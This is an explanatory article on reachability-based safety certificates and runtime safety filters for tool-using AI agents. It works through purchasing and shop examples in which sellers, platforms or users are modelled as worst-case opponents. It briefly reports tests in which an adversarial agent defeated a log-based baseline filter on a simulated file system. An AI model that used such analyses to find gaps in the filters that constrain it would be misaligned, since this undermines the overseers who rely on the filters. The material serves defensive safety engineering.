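# Users, markets and other software as worst-case opponents in reachability-based safety certificates

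## What a safety certificate promises when other parties can react

An AI agent is a program that runs on a language model and acts by calling tools such as a web browser or a payment system. A safety certificate for an agent is a checkable argument that, from a given starting situation, the agent can stay out of the situations its designers have forbidden. The argument depends on assumptions, many of them about third parties. A third party is anything outside the agent, such as a user, a market or another program, whose behaviour affects the outcome and may respond to what the agent does.

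Engineers have written safety certificates for aircraft and robots for decades, often with wind or worn motors as the outside influence. Wind does not react to an autopilot's habits, but a seller who notices that a buyer never compares prices may well charge more. Some researchers therefore model third parties as an opponent, a player in a mathematical game who tries to make the agent fail.

### States, failure and the safe set

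The vocabulary comes from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems over time. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe a system by its state $x$ (everything needed to predict its behaviour), the control $u$ that the machine chooses at each step, and a disturbance $d$ that stands for whatever the model cannot predict. A function gives the next state:

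$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k).$$

Suppose a workshop hands its purchasing account to an agent. The agent must buy one part a week for ten weeks from a single seller, because the workshop has already promised the finished goods. The account must never reach zero. The state is the balance $b$, the number $n$ of purchases still to make and the current price $p$. The seller's pricing is the disturbance. Each week the agent chooses only whether to get a rival quote before it buys.

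The failure set contains the states the agent must never enter, here every state with a balance of zero or less. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar case, a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. The paper defines failure by the user's balance rather than the wording of the agent's output, so that the analysis can follow the effect of a purchase over many later steps.

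Failure can be unavoidable even from a state outside the failure set. An agent with 100 dollars in the account, ten purchases still to make and a price of 40 has not failed yet, but nothing it does can prevent failure. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. The safe set excludes such states and contains only those from which some policy (a rule for choosing the agent's actions) avoids the failure set whatever the outside world does within the model's limits.

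Nobody can check every possible future individually, so certificates usually rely on forward invariance. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a set as forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. If the set also contains no failure states, a system that starts inside it never reaches one. The standard test uses a function $h$ that is zero on the set's boundary and positive inside, and checks that $h$ never decreases when the system is at the boundary. The paper traces this test to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s.

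For the workshop, assume that the price stays at 40 and let $h = b - 40n$. Each purchase lowers $b$ by 40 and $n$ by one, so $h$ does not change. If $h$ starts positive, it stays positive, and so does the balance. This argument and the price assumption together form a certificate for any account that starts with more than 400 dollars.

A certificate is sound if no allowed opponent can force failure from a state it certifies as safe. Soundness therefore depends on which opponents are allowed. The argument above is sound if the seller always charges 40, but it guarantees nothing if the seller charges 50. Hsu and colleagues likewise describe a guarantee as setting out conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen, in reply to the complaint that safety guarantees aim at an impossible "absolute safety". Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, speak of if–then certificates,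 under which failure is impossible as long as the assumptions hold, so any failure means that an assumption was false.

Soundness is also easy to achieve if the agent is allowed to stop. If the workshop had made no promises, the agent could stop buying and every positive balance would be safe. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) always let the agent halt and hand over to a human, and they call the rule that permits only this "safe and useless".

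### Four models of one seller

The designer still has to decide what the seller can do. The table lists four answers, with invented prices in dollars. A rival quote costs the agent 2 dollars.

| Model | What the seller may do | Balance needed for ten purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Charge 40 every week | More than 400 |
| Random noise | Charge 30 or 50 with equal probability, independently each week | 450 is enough with probability 94.5% |
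| Bounded disturbance | Charge anything from 30 to 50 | More than 500 |
| Opponent | Start at 40, then add up to 5 after every purchase the agent makes without a rival quote | More than 625 if the agent never gets a quote; more than 418 if it gets one every week except the last |

With a fixed price, the designer assumes that the seller learns nothing about the buyer or doesn't act on what it learns. With random noise, prices can vary, but the designer assumes that the seller's knowledge of the buyer doesn't change the odds. The agent is then guaranteed to avoid failure with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the example, $\delta$ is about 5.5%, the chance that eight or more of the ten weeks are expensive. Hsu and colleagues consider such guarantees suitable where the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner, and point out that the guarantees permit some failures even when every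 modelling assumption is true.

The bounded disturbance doesn't require probabilities. The agent must avoid failure for every sequence of prices in the range, so the certificate also covers a seller who learns, provided the seller never raises the price above 50.

Mathematically, assuming a bounded disturbance is already close to assuming an adversary. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that a worst-case disturbance can be modeled as an adversary even though it does not react to anything, because one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for the control chosen. In practice, the two models differ in where the bound comes from. The limits on a gust of wind do not depend on which autopilot is flying, but a price range of 30 to 50 dollars may only record what the seller used to charge, and a seller who discovers a careless customer has a reason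 to charge more. In the last row of the table, if the agent never gets a quote, the price can pass 50 dollars in the fourth week. An account of 501 dollars, which the bounded model certifies, can then run out in the ninth.

To model the seller as an opponent, the designer specifies its action set, the moves available to it, and assumes that it will always pick the most harmful one. The available moves may depend on the state and on what the agent has done. From the first day, the certificate covers even a seller who has learned the agent's habits perfectly. The assumed aim is unrealistic, because a real seller wants revenue and perhaps a returning customer, and has no interest in emptying the account for its own sake.

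In exchange the designer gets a policy as well as a number. A quote costs 2 dollars and prevents a rise of 5 dollars in every later week, so the agent should get one each week until the last. The safe set then consists of the states with

$$b > pn + 2(n-1).$$

A safety filter can enforce this while the agent works. It checks each proposed action at runtime and replaces any that would leave the safe set with one from a fallback policy designed only to avoid failure. Suppose the agent starts with 500 dollars and can choose to skip the quote in any week. The filter lets it skip in the first two weeks, after which the balance is 415 dollars and the price may be 50. A third skip would leave 365 dollars and a price of 55 with seven purchases to go, which need more than 397 dollars. The filter therefore makes the agent get a quote every week from the third through the ninth, and even against the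 worst seller the account finishes with one dollar. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, argue for filters of this sort wherever learned controllers run in open environments, because learning methods often provide few formal guarantees.

### Why earlier data are not enough

A designer might prefer to measure the seller's behavior. Baheri and Wei show what measurement can establish when the environment does not adapt. They reduce the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files, and estimate from logs how often each action in each situation led to each result. They then put a margin of error around the estimates and compute the highest probability of harm within that margin for any agent that obeys their filter. The calculation therefore covers the worst-case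 agent, but it assumes that the environment's odds are fixed, though unknown.

Baheri and Wei ran one test on a simulated file system, using logs from 4,000 episodes of a competent agent that never went near the hazards. A baseline method treated the estimated frequencies as exact and certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent then did harm in all 200 repetitions. Baheri and Wei's filter treats any untried action as maximally uncertain. It blocked 4.2% of situation-action combinations, and the same kind of adversary did no harm, so a filter based on logs can protect against a hazard that never occurred in them. In a further test with seven agents, six of them running on language models, the filter allowed no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes.

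The certificates cannot cover a change that the agent itself causes. Baheri and Wei assume that the result of an action depends only on the situation and the action, not on which agent chose it, and they explicitly exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity. This is reasonable for a file system, since a delete command does the same thing whoever issues it.

A safety certificate based on past records can fail when the seller reacts to the buyer, and the records would not reveal this. Suppose they cover a thousand customers who each bought once, many with a rival quote and many without. The seller knew nothing about any of them and charged them all 40 dollars. From these records, quotes appear to be a waste of money, and any balance over 400 dollars appears to be enough. But if a new agent comes back every week without a quote, the seller can notice and raise the price, and an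 account of 401 dollars can be empty in the eighth week. Records of another thousand one-time customers would not have exposed the problem and would only have made the estimate look more precise.

Baheri and Wei allow for some dependence on the past. The designer declares a tolerance $\eta$ for how much the outcome probabilities may shift with history, measured as the sum of their absolute changes. This adds at most $T\eta/2$ to the certified risk over $T$ steps. With ten purchases and $\eta = 0.02$, that is up to ten percentage points. With $\eta = 0.2$, the addition can reach 100 points, which makes the bound useless. The designer also cannot get the right $\eta$ from the logs for a seller who has yet to meet the agent. Baheri and Wei's statistical test can detect dependence on the past, but they acknowledge that passing it does not prove there is none.

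### From missiles to chatbots

The alternative is to build the reaction into the calculation, an approach that began as military research. In 1948, Rufus Isaacs joined the mathematics department of the RAND Corporation, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force. According to *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, a biography on the mathematics history site MacTutor, researchers there kept proposing ways for a missile to chase an aircraft and then discarding them, because the pilot could always do something else. Isaacs concluded that finding the best pursuit also required finding the best evasion. His first report on the subject, in 1951, included the problem of a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954) took up the formal definition of a differential game, in which the players steer a system that changes continuously.

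Few people outside RAND could read Isaacs's theory of differential games before his book came out in 1965. Breitner notes in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* that until then it had appeared only in internal papers. In 1969 Isaacs was still complaining that readers missed the subject's distinguishing feature, the presence of "two players with contrary purposes".

Around 2000, researchers applied the method to civil aviation, where planners wanted to let aircraft choose their own routes and needed software to resolve conflicts between them. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000) places a protected cylinder, 2.5 nautical miles in radius, around each aircraft and looks for manoeuvres that keep the cylinders from overlapping. It describes such a manoeuvre as "proven to be safe within the limits of the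 models used". In the version that Bansal and colleagues present, one aircraft is the controller and the other is the disturbance, although nobody supposes that the second pilot wants a collision. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) gives an algorithm for such games based on the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation.

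In the 2010s the second player was increasingly a person, such as a cyclist or pedestrian near an automated car, or a pilot sharing control with a computer. Bajcsy and Fisac report that, without good models of people, the safest course was to assume worst-case behavior, and that the machines were often too cautious even in ordinary encounters. Researchers responded by narrowing the range of human actions they guarded against, using hand-written rules, data or models of human planning.

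In 2024, Bajcsy and Fisac proposed extending the game to AI systems and their users. They argue that an AI system is always uncertain about a user's state of mind, so it should be able to stay safe whatever the user might conceivably do. Pandya and colleagues have since trained a safety filter for language-model agents, but their main formulation has no second player. In their shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items from a cart before checkout, and the filter kept the total under a $50 budget for seven of eight starting carts.

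Assuming a worst-case opponent lets the workshop's designer certify safety without estimating probabilities or explaining the seller's motives. The designer needs only a correct limit on how fast the price can rise. But the looser that limit has to be before anyone can trust it, the fewer balances can be certified as safe. Hsu and colleagues observe that some set of disturbances will fit any history. In the extreme case, the disturbance alone determines the next state, and no balance is safe because the model allows the seller to do anything.

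## How a reachability game computes the safe set

The workshop's safe set took only a short calculation because the worst-case seller's plan was obviously to raise the price by 5 dollars whenever the agent skips a quote. In most games, the most harmful move changes from state to state and nobody can write it down in advance, so Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes it. The method assigns each state a number, called its value, whose sign shows whether the state is in the safe set.

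### The value of a state

The next state is $f(x,u,d)$, where $u$ is the agent's action and $d$ is the opponent's, taken from its action set $D(x)$. The opponent can represent things other than people or programs. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), $d$ covers hostile agents, wind gusts and errors in the model itself, such as friction that the designer left out.

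The designer then picks a margin function $g(x)$ that is negative in the failure set and zero or positive everywhere else. A common choice is the distance to failure. For an account, the balance will do. The value of a state is the smallest margin from that moment on, when the agent plays to keep this minimum high and the opponent plays to push it down:

$$V(x_0)=\max_{\text{agent's policy}}\;\min_{\text{opponent's policy}}\;\min_{k\ge 0}\;g(x_k).$$

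The value is the lowest margin still to come if the agent plays perfectly against the worst seller. With 100 dollars, ten purchases to make and a price of 40, the workshop has a current margin of 100. Its value is $100-10\cdot 40-9\cdot 2=-318$, because even an agent that uses its quotes perfectly ends 318 dollars overdrawn against that seller.

If $V(x)\ge 0$, some policy keeps the margin from ever going negative, so $x$ is safe. If $V(x)<0$, the opponent can force failure. The safe set is therefore

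$$\{x : V(x)\ge 0\},$$

and it is the largest one the model allows, since every state left out is one the agent can lose. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, contrast this with most hand-built barrier functions, which certify only part of it. Papers differ about a value of exactly zero. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) counts it as unsafe, because there the failure set includes its own boundary.

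In Isaacs's theory, a game with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the agent fails, is a game of kind. Bansal and colleagues explain that the margin function turns this into a game of degree, with a numerical score that standard methods can optimise.

Comparing every policy with every other would take far too long. The Isaacs equation avoids this by tying the value of each state to the values one step later:

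$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\,g(x),\;\max_{u}\;\min_{d\in D(x)}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

For each action $u$, the inner minimum selects the worst next state the opponent can cause. The opponent chooses after seeing $u$, an advantage discussed in the next section. The maximum picks the action whose worst case is best. The value is the lowest margin along the whole path, so the outer minimum takes the smaller of the current margin and the worst future margin.

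The equation can be solved by starting with $V_0=g$, substituting $V_0$ into the right-hand side to get $V_1$, and repeating. $V_k(x)$ is the smallest margin over the next $k$ steps. These values never increase from one round to the next, and once they stop changing, they satisfy the equation.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose an agent runs a shop on an online platform. The agent's balance is a whole number capped at 5, and the agent fails if the balance falls to 0 or below. Each week the agent chooses to stay or leave. If it stays, it earns 1 and the platform takes a fee of 0, 1 or 2. If it leaves, it pays 2 and the game ends, and the outcome is safe if at least 1 remains.

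The shortcut for a finite game like this is to delete losing states until none are left. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) gives the general version. After $i$ rounds, the deleted states are those from which the opponent can force failure within $i$ steps. When a round deletes no new states, all the remaining states are safe.

The first round deletes a balance of 1, because staying can bring it to $1+1-2=0$ and the agent can't afford to leave. The second round deletes a balance of 2, because staying can bring it to 1, which has already been deleted, and leaving brings it to 0. A balance of 3 remains because the agent can leave at once and keep 1. From 4 and 5, it can leave with 2 and 3 respectively. Nothing more can be deleted, so the safe set is 3, 4 and 5.

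The Isaacs equation gives the same answer in more detail. Here the margin is the balance minus 1, so it is negative exactly when the agent has failed.

| Steps considered | Balance 1 | Balance 2 | Balance 3 | Balance 4 | Balance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (margin only) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or more | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A negative entry marks a deleted state. The value of 2 at a balance of 5 means the agent can guarantee, by leaving immediately, that it never has less than 3. At a balance of 3, the value is zero and the agent leaves with one unit.

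If the platform can take at most 1, staying never lowers the balance, so the first round deletes nothing and all five states are safe. Raising the largest possible fee by one unit therefore removes two of the five states from the safe set. At the higher fee, the other three remain safe only because of the exit. Without it, the deletions would continue until no state was left.

### Continuous time and the gradient

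Many systems change continuously, and $f(x,u,d)$ then gives the rate of change of the state instead of the next state. For a game that ends at time $T$, the value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest margin between time $t$ and $T$ under best play. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

$$\min\Big\{\,g(x)-V(x,t),\;\;\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\min_{d}\,\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=g(x).$$

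The gradient $\nabla V$ gives how fast the value changes with each state variable. Its product with $f$ is the rate at which the system's movement raises or lowers the value. The max-min of this product is called the Hamiltonian. The derivative $\partial V/\partial t$ adds the effect of time running out, which helps the agent because the opponent has less time to do harm. The condition at $T$ sets the value equal to the current margin, since no time remains.

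Both quantities inside the braces must be at least zero, and at least one must equal zero. Where $V$ is below $g$, the worst moment lies in the future, and the value stays constant along the path while both sides play optimally. Where $V$ equals $g$, the worst moment is now, and the agent can prevent anything worse.

An account shows both cases. Let the agent earn between 0 and 1 dollar a day, let the opponent charge between 0 and 2, and let failure be an overdraft, so that $g=b$. The solution is

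$$V(b,t)=b-(T-t).$$

The gradient of $V$ with respect to $b$ is 1, so the agent earns as much as it can and the opponent charges as much as it can. The Hamiltonian is $1-2=-1$ and the time derivative is $+1$, so they sum to zero. With ten days to go, the account needs at least 10 dollars to be safe. If the opponent can charge at most half a dollar a day, the agent can keep the balance from falling, and $V=b$ at all times.

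The gradient's sign matters more when the helpful direction is less obvious. Oh and colleagues test their method on an upright pendulum that fails if it leans more than 60 degrees. A motor torque $u$ between −20 and 20 and a disturbance $F$ between −2 and 2 both affect how its angular speed $\omega$ changes:

$$\dot\omega=10\sin\theta+\tfrac12u+\tfrac12F\cos\theta.$$

Only the product of $\partial V/\partial\omega$ with this expression involves $u$ or $F$. If $\partial V/\partial\omega$ is positive, more speed would make the pendulum safer, so the motor pushes with $+20$ and the opponent with $-2$. If it is negative, both forces reverse. Solving for the value function therefore also gives the agent's best response and the most harmful disturbance in every state. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also gets commands that are always at one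 limit or the other for a car on a race track, in a version of the problem with no opponent.

The value function can have kinks, where it has no gradient, so mathematicians use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, which still applies at a kink. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) proves under mild conditions that the value function is the only continuous viscosity solution, so a solver that finds a continuous viscosity solution has found the value function.

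### Goals, deadlines and soft limits

Avoiding failure may not get the job done. In a reach-avoid game the agent must also reach a goal, and it must stay out of the failure set until it does. Let $r(x)$ be positive at the goal and negative elsewhere. A path's score is now the best result over all stopping times $s$, where each counts only as much as the smaller of $r$ at time $s$ and the lowest margin up to then. With $k+1$ steps left, the recursion becomes

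$$V_{k+1}(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max\big\{r(x),\;\max_u\min_{d}V_k(f(x,u,d))\big\}\Big\},\qquad V_0=\min\{g,r\}.$$

The added $r(x)$ lets the agent stop and collect its result if it is already at the goal. In continuous time the same change gives

$$\min\Big\{g-V,\;\max\big\{r-V,\;\tfrac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_u\min_d\nabla V\cdot f\big\}\Big\}=0.$$

Suppose the goal in the shop game is to close the shop with at least 1 left. If fees are at most 1, every balance is safe, but from 1 or 2 the agent can't be sure of ever closing, because the platform can take 1 each week and keep the balance from changing. Only 3, 4 and 5 are certified for the reach-avoid game. A certificate that covers only failure would let the agent stay on the platform forever without reaching its goal.

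Recent work by Hirsch and colleagues adds a task with two ways to succeed: reach a goal by the deadline, or be in an acceptable state at the deadline. For example, a purchasing agent might have to get a part by Friday or else still have enough money on Friday to pay for a courier. Solving the two halves separately and accepting a state if either half is winnable can miss states from which the agent can win the combined task. In their counterexample, a point starts at −2 on a line. The agent can add a speed of 0 to 1, and the opponent can add −1 to 1. The agent succeeds if the point enters the interval from −1 to 1 within four seconds, or if it is below 1 at the end. The opponent can keep the point out of the interval by pushing left, or make it finish at 1 or above by pushing right. It can't do both, because a point that finishes at 1 or above must have entered the interval on the way, so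 the agent always succeeds even though it can't guarantee either half alone.

The mistake is more dangerous when the requirements must hold together. From the same state, an agent may have one policy that never overdraws the account and another that always meets the deadline, but no policy that does both. Separate certificates for the two requirements then do not guarantee that the agent can meet both, so the designer has to solve the combined game.

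Some limits allow short violations. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) lets the designer set a budget for the total time the system may spend outside a soft limit, while hard limits stay absolute. The method adds a state variable that starts at the budget and decreases while the system is outside the soft limit. A zero budget gives the ordinary reach-avoid set, and increasing the budget never shrinks it.

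The main example is an airliner that has lost engine power and must land within ten seconds in the worst allowed wind. Its speed must stay between 61 and 83 metres per second, and the recommended range is 66 to 78. From above about 22 metres, the method can guarantee a safe landing only if the aircraft may leave the recommended range for a while. Similarly, the workshop could let its account drop below 100 dollars for up to three days in total, but never to zero.

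The failure set can also depend on context. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) makes the margin a function of the state and a context, such as the shape of a race track, and defines a value function for each fixed context. For a purchasing agent, the context could be each customer's spending limit.

### From the value function to a safety filter

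The value function supplies both parts of a safety filter. The fallback policy takes the action with the best worst case:

$$\pi_{\text{fallback}}(x)=\arg\max_{u}\min_{d\in D(x)}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big).$$

The runtime check lets a proposed action $u$ through only if

$$\min_{d\in D(x)}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\ge 0.$$

Suppose the shop agent always wants to stay, and the platform may take up to 2. At a balance of 5, the worst next balance is 4, which is safe, so the filter lets the agent stay. At 4, the worst next balance is 3, which is also safe. At 3, staying could lead to 2, which is unsafe, so the filter makes the agent leave with 1. The filter therefore lets the agent keep trading as long as the worst next balance is safe. The fallback policy alone would have closed the shop in the first week, because leaving from 5 guarantees the largest margin.

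Wang and colleagues note that waiting until the last moment can make a robot switch back and forth between the two policies and move erratically if its task controller keeps pushing towards the boundary. Oh and colleagues instead limit how far the value may fall in one step. They require the worst next value to be at least $\beta(V(x))$, where $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0)=0$ and $\beta(r)\le r$, and choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one. With $\beta(r)=r/2$, the shop agent can still stay at 5, because the rule allows the value to fall from 2 to 1. At 4 the rule does not allow a fall from 1 to 0, so the agent leaves a step earlier and keeps 2.

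Oh and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter on a simulated four-legged robot that a trained opponent pushed with up to 50 newtons of force. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% without a filter, 38% with the last-moment filter and 100% with the gradual one. Both filters are perfectly safe in theory, but here they relied on a neural network's approximation of the value function, and errors are harder to recover from with the last-moment filter because it leaves no margin.

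### Which third parties the certificate covers

The proof that the filter works is short. Start in a state with $V(x)\ge 0$. If the filter accepts the proposed action, the next value is at least zero for every move in $D(x)$, by the runtime check. If it uses the fallback action, the Isaacs equation gives

$$\min_{d\in D(x)}V\big(f(x,\pi_{\text{fallback}}(x),d)\big)\ge V(x)\ge 0.$$

Either way the next state is safe, and the same argument applies again from there. The agent therefore never enters the failure set.

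The certificate is sound as long as each of the third party's moves lies in $D(x)$, whatever the reason for the move. It therefore covers a greedy platform, a careless one and one that sets its fees at random. Oh and colleagues write the opponent as a rule that depends only on the current state, but the certificate also covers a platform that remembers every past sale, because the filter has already checked each fee it could charge.

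The analysis also covers third parties that work together if $D(x)$ contains their combined moves. Suppose the platform and a payment service can each take 0 or 1 a week. A designer who analyses either one alone finds all five balances safe. Together they can take 2, so the safe set is only 3, 4 and 5, whether they conspire or happen to charge in the same week. A separate certificate for each third party would be correct about that party alone, but an agent that relied on both certificates could still go broke from a balance of 2.

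Giving the opponent more moves can never enlarge the safe set. Let $D(x)\subseteq D'(x)$ in every state, and take a state that is safe against the larger set $D'$. Some policy avoids failure against every opponent that uses moves from $D'$. Opponents limited to $D$ are among these, so the same policy works against them, and the state is safe against $D$ as well. Hence

$$\text{safe set for } D'\subseteq\text{safe set for } D.$$

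A designer who is unsure of the largest possible fee can therefore assume a higher maximum and keep the certificate sound. Assuming a lower maximum adds balances to the safe set, but trusting those additional balances requires good evidence that the fee stays within the lower limit.

The rest of the model has to be right as well. The filter must have the current balance, and $f$ must describe what each action does. If the platform can freeze the account but $f$ doesn't include that event, the proof doesn't cover freezes.

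### The cost of a grid

For continuous systems, the standard method divides the state space into a grid and stores a value at every node. With $m$ points per variable and $n$ variables, the grid has $m^n$ nodes. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware. Their race car model has five variables (two position coordinates, a heading, a speed and a turning rate), and its grid of 122 by 82 by 72 by 13 by 17 points has about 159 million nodes. A sixth variable with 50 points would bring the total to about 8 billion. A finer grid also forces the solver to take smaller time steps, so computing time grows faster than the number of nodes.

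Finite games grow in the same way. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the standard algorithm for solving them, which takes time proportional to the size of the game, but the game grows quickly as variables are added. The workshop's problem, with balances up to 1,000 dollars, up to ten purchases and 100 possible prices, has a million states. With three sellers who each set their own price, it has 10 billion. Every soft limit with its own budget adds another variable.

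Neural networks can approximate the value function in much larger games, but the approximation alone guarantees nothing. Another approach is to solve an easier game with a stronger opponent. If the dynamics are linear, the Hopf formula computes the value at each state separately, without a grid, and researchers have used it on systems with up to 4,096 variables. Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024), in *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, extend it to nonlinear systems. They replace the true dynamics with a linear model, bound the error, and let the opponent choose any error within that bound. If the agent can stay safe from a given state against this opponent, it can also do so in the original game, because the true error is one of the opponent's options. They applied the method to a five-car pursuit game with 15 state variables, far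 too many for a grid. However, a worse linear fit gives the opponent more options, so the method can certify fewer states.

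## What the opponent knows and when it moves

Against a fixed deterministic policy, an opponent that watches the agent and adjusts is no more dangerous than a bounded disturbance, provided both can make the same moves. The workshop's 501-dollar account ran out because the opponent could charge more than 50 dollars. The same prices, set before the first week, would also have emptied the account.

### Replaying an adaptive opponent

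A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history. If such a policy starts in state $x_0$ and fails at step $k$ against an adaptive opponent, it will fail again from $x_0$ against a fixed recording of that opponent's moves $d_0,\dots,d_{k-1}$. The policy takes the same first action and meets the same first move, so the second state is the same, and so on up to the failure at step $k$.

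The converse is immediate, because a recording is an adaptive opponent that ignores what it sees. A deterministic policy therefore avoids failure against every adaptive opponent exactly when it avoids failure against every fixed sequence of allowed moves, including the worst one, which may seem to have been written with the policy in view. *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015) gives the continuous-time version as Berkovitz's lemma: against a fixed feedback policy, the best adaptive strategy does no better than the best signal chosen in advance.

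Suppose the workshop's agent gets a rival quote only in even weeks. A seller who watches for missing quotes can raise the price by 5 dollars after each odd week. The prices are then 40, 45, 45, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60, 60 and 65 dollars, and the five quotes bring the total to 535 dollars. A seller who never watches the agent but happens to charge the same prices costs it just as much, so the account needs more than 535 dollars in both cases. This also makes testing easier, because a tester can try fixed sequences of moves instead of devising strategies. If the opponent has two moves per step, the tester can check a fixed policy over ten steps by trying 1,024 sequences.

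The argument has to fix the policy first and then show that it avoids failure for every sequence of prices. It is much easier to show that for each sequence of prices *some* sequence of purchases would have avoided failure, but an agent could use that fact only if it knew the prices in advance.

### A matching game

Adaptation and information start to matter when the agent's policy is random or when one side sees the other's move. We can see how much they matter in a small game where the agent and the opponent each pick a bit, 0 or 1, every round, and the agent fails if the bits match.

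| Information in each round | Chance that the agent survives $n$ rounds |
|---|---|
| The opponent sees the agent's bit before picking | 0 |
| The agent sees the opponent's bit before picking | 1 |
| Neither sees the other's bit, and the agent follows a deterministic rule that the opponent knows | 0 |
| Neither sees the other's bit, and the agent tosses a fair coin | $(1/2)^n$ |

An agent that chooses each bit by tossing a fair coin survives ten rounds about once in a thousand games. When both sides choose simultaneously, no other policy can guarantee better odds, because an opponent that also tosses a fair coin matches the agent's bit half the time whatever the agent does.

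Guarantees based on average behaviour are the most fragile when the opponent knows the agent's policy. Suppose that in past records the opponent picked 1 in 90% of rounds, independently each time. An agent that always picks 0 would survive ten rounds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. But an opponent that knows this policy picks 0 and wins in the first round, so a worst-case analysis would not certify the agent.

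Randomising improves the agent's odds in the simultaneous game, but it doesn't help the agent get the kind of certificate described so far, which rules out failure completely. Suppose a random policy with finitely many actions avoided failure with probability one against every opponent. Any failure happens after a finite number of steps, and every finite run of actions the policy might take has positive probability, so none of those runs can end in failure. The agent could then replace each random choice with a fixed choice among the actions the policy might have taken and be just as safe.

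For the same reason, when the real moves are simultaneous, a designer who wants certainty can let the opponent see the agent's action without certifying fewer states. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) studies games in which both players move at once. Its algorithm for finding the set of states a player can be sure of staying in keeps a state only if a single action works against every possible opposing move. The same rule deleted states from the shop game, where the opponent saw the agent's action first. The opponent's extra information shrinks the certified set only relative to a model in which the agent sees the opponent's move, or to a guarantee that accepts some probability of failure.

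### Secrets and coin tosses

Computer scientists studying online algorithms, which must answer each request before seeing the next, worked out how much randomness helps against different opponents. In *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994) distinguish an oblivious adversary, which knows the algorithm but writes the whole list of requests in advance, from an adaptive one, which chooses each request after seeing the earlier answers. Albers, in *Online algorithms*, says the crucial question is whether the adversary may see the outcomes of the algorithm's earlier random choices.

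For a deterministic algorithm the two adversaries are equally strong, because anyone who knows the algorithm can predict its answers. For a randomized one the difference can be large. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a cache that holds $K$ pages of memory, where the algorithm chooses which page to remove when a new one arrives. Its competitive ratio is roughly the number of pages it loads divided by the fewest possible with hindsight, on the worst list of requests. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio below $K$, but a randomized one can achieve $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$ against an oblivious adversary. For a cache of 100 pages, these ratios are 100 and about 5.2.

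The advantage of randomizing disappears against a strong enough adaptive adversary. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if a randomized algorithm achieves some competitive ratio against an adversary that sees every past answer and serves its own requests optimally in hindsight, some deterministic algorithm achieves the same ratio. They treat the problem as a game. If the adversary can't force a win from the current position, every request it might make has an answer that leads to another position where it can't force a win, and a deterministic algorithm can always choose such an answer.

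An adaptive opponent can also learn a secret. In a variant of the matching game, the opponent may guess only once, in any round, and the agent survives if the guess is wrong. If the agent tosses one coin at the start and repeats the result in every round, a guess fixed in advance succeeds half the time, but an adaptive opponent can watch the first round, guess in the second and always succeed. If the agent tosses a new coin each round, watching doesn't help and the agent survives half the time. A purchasing agent that picks a secret spending limit at random and keeps it for a year has the same weakness, since a seller can learn the limit by noticing which offers the agent refuses.

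Missing information can hurt the agent as well. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) studies a defender who sees an attacker's position only after a delay. The paper finds the region that the attacker can be sure of reaching by combining the regions for all the positions the attacker could have moved to during the delay. In *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026), two attackers hide their top speeds from one defender. The paper identifies the states in which knowing those speeds would change which attacker the defender should catch first. In those states, the attackers may gain by moving slowly at the start.

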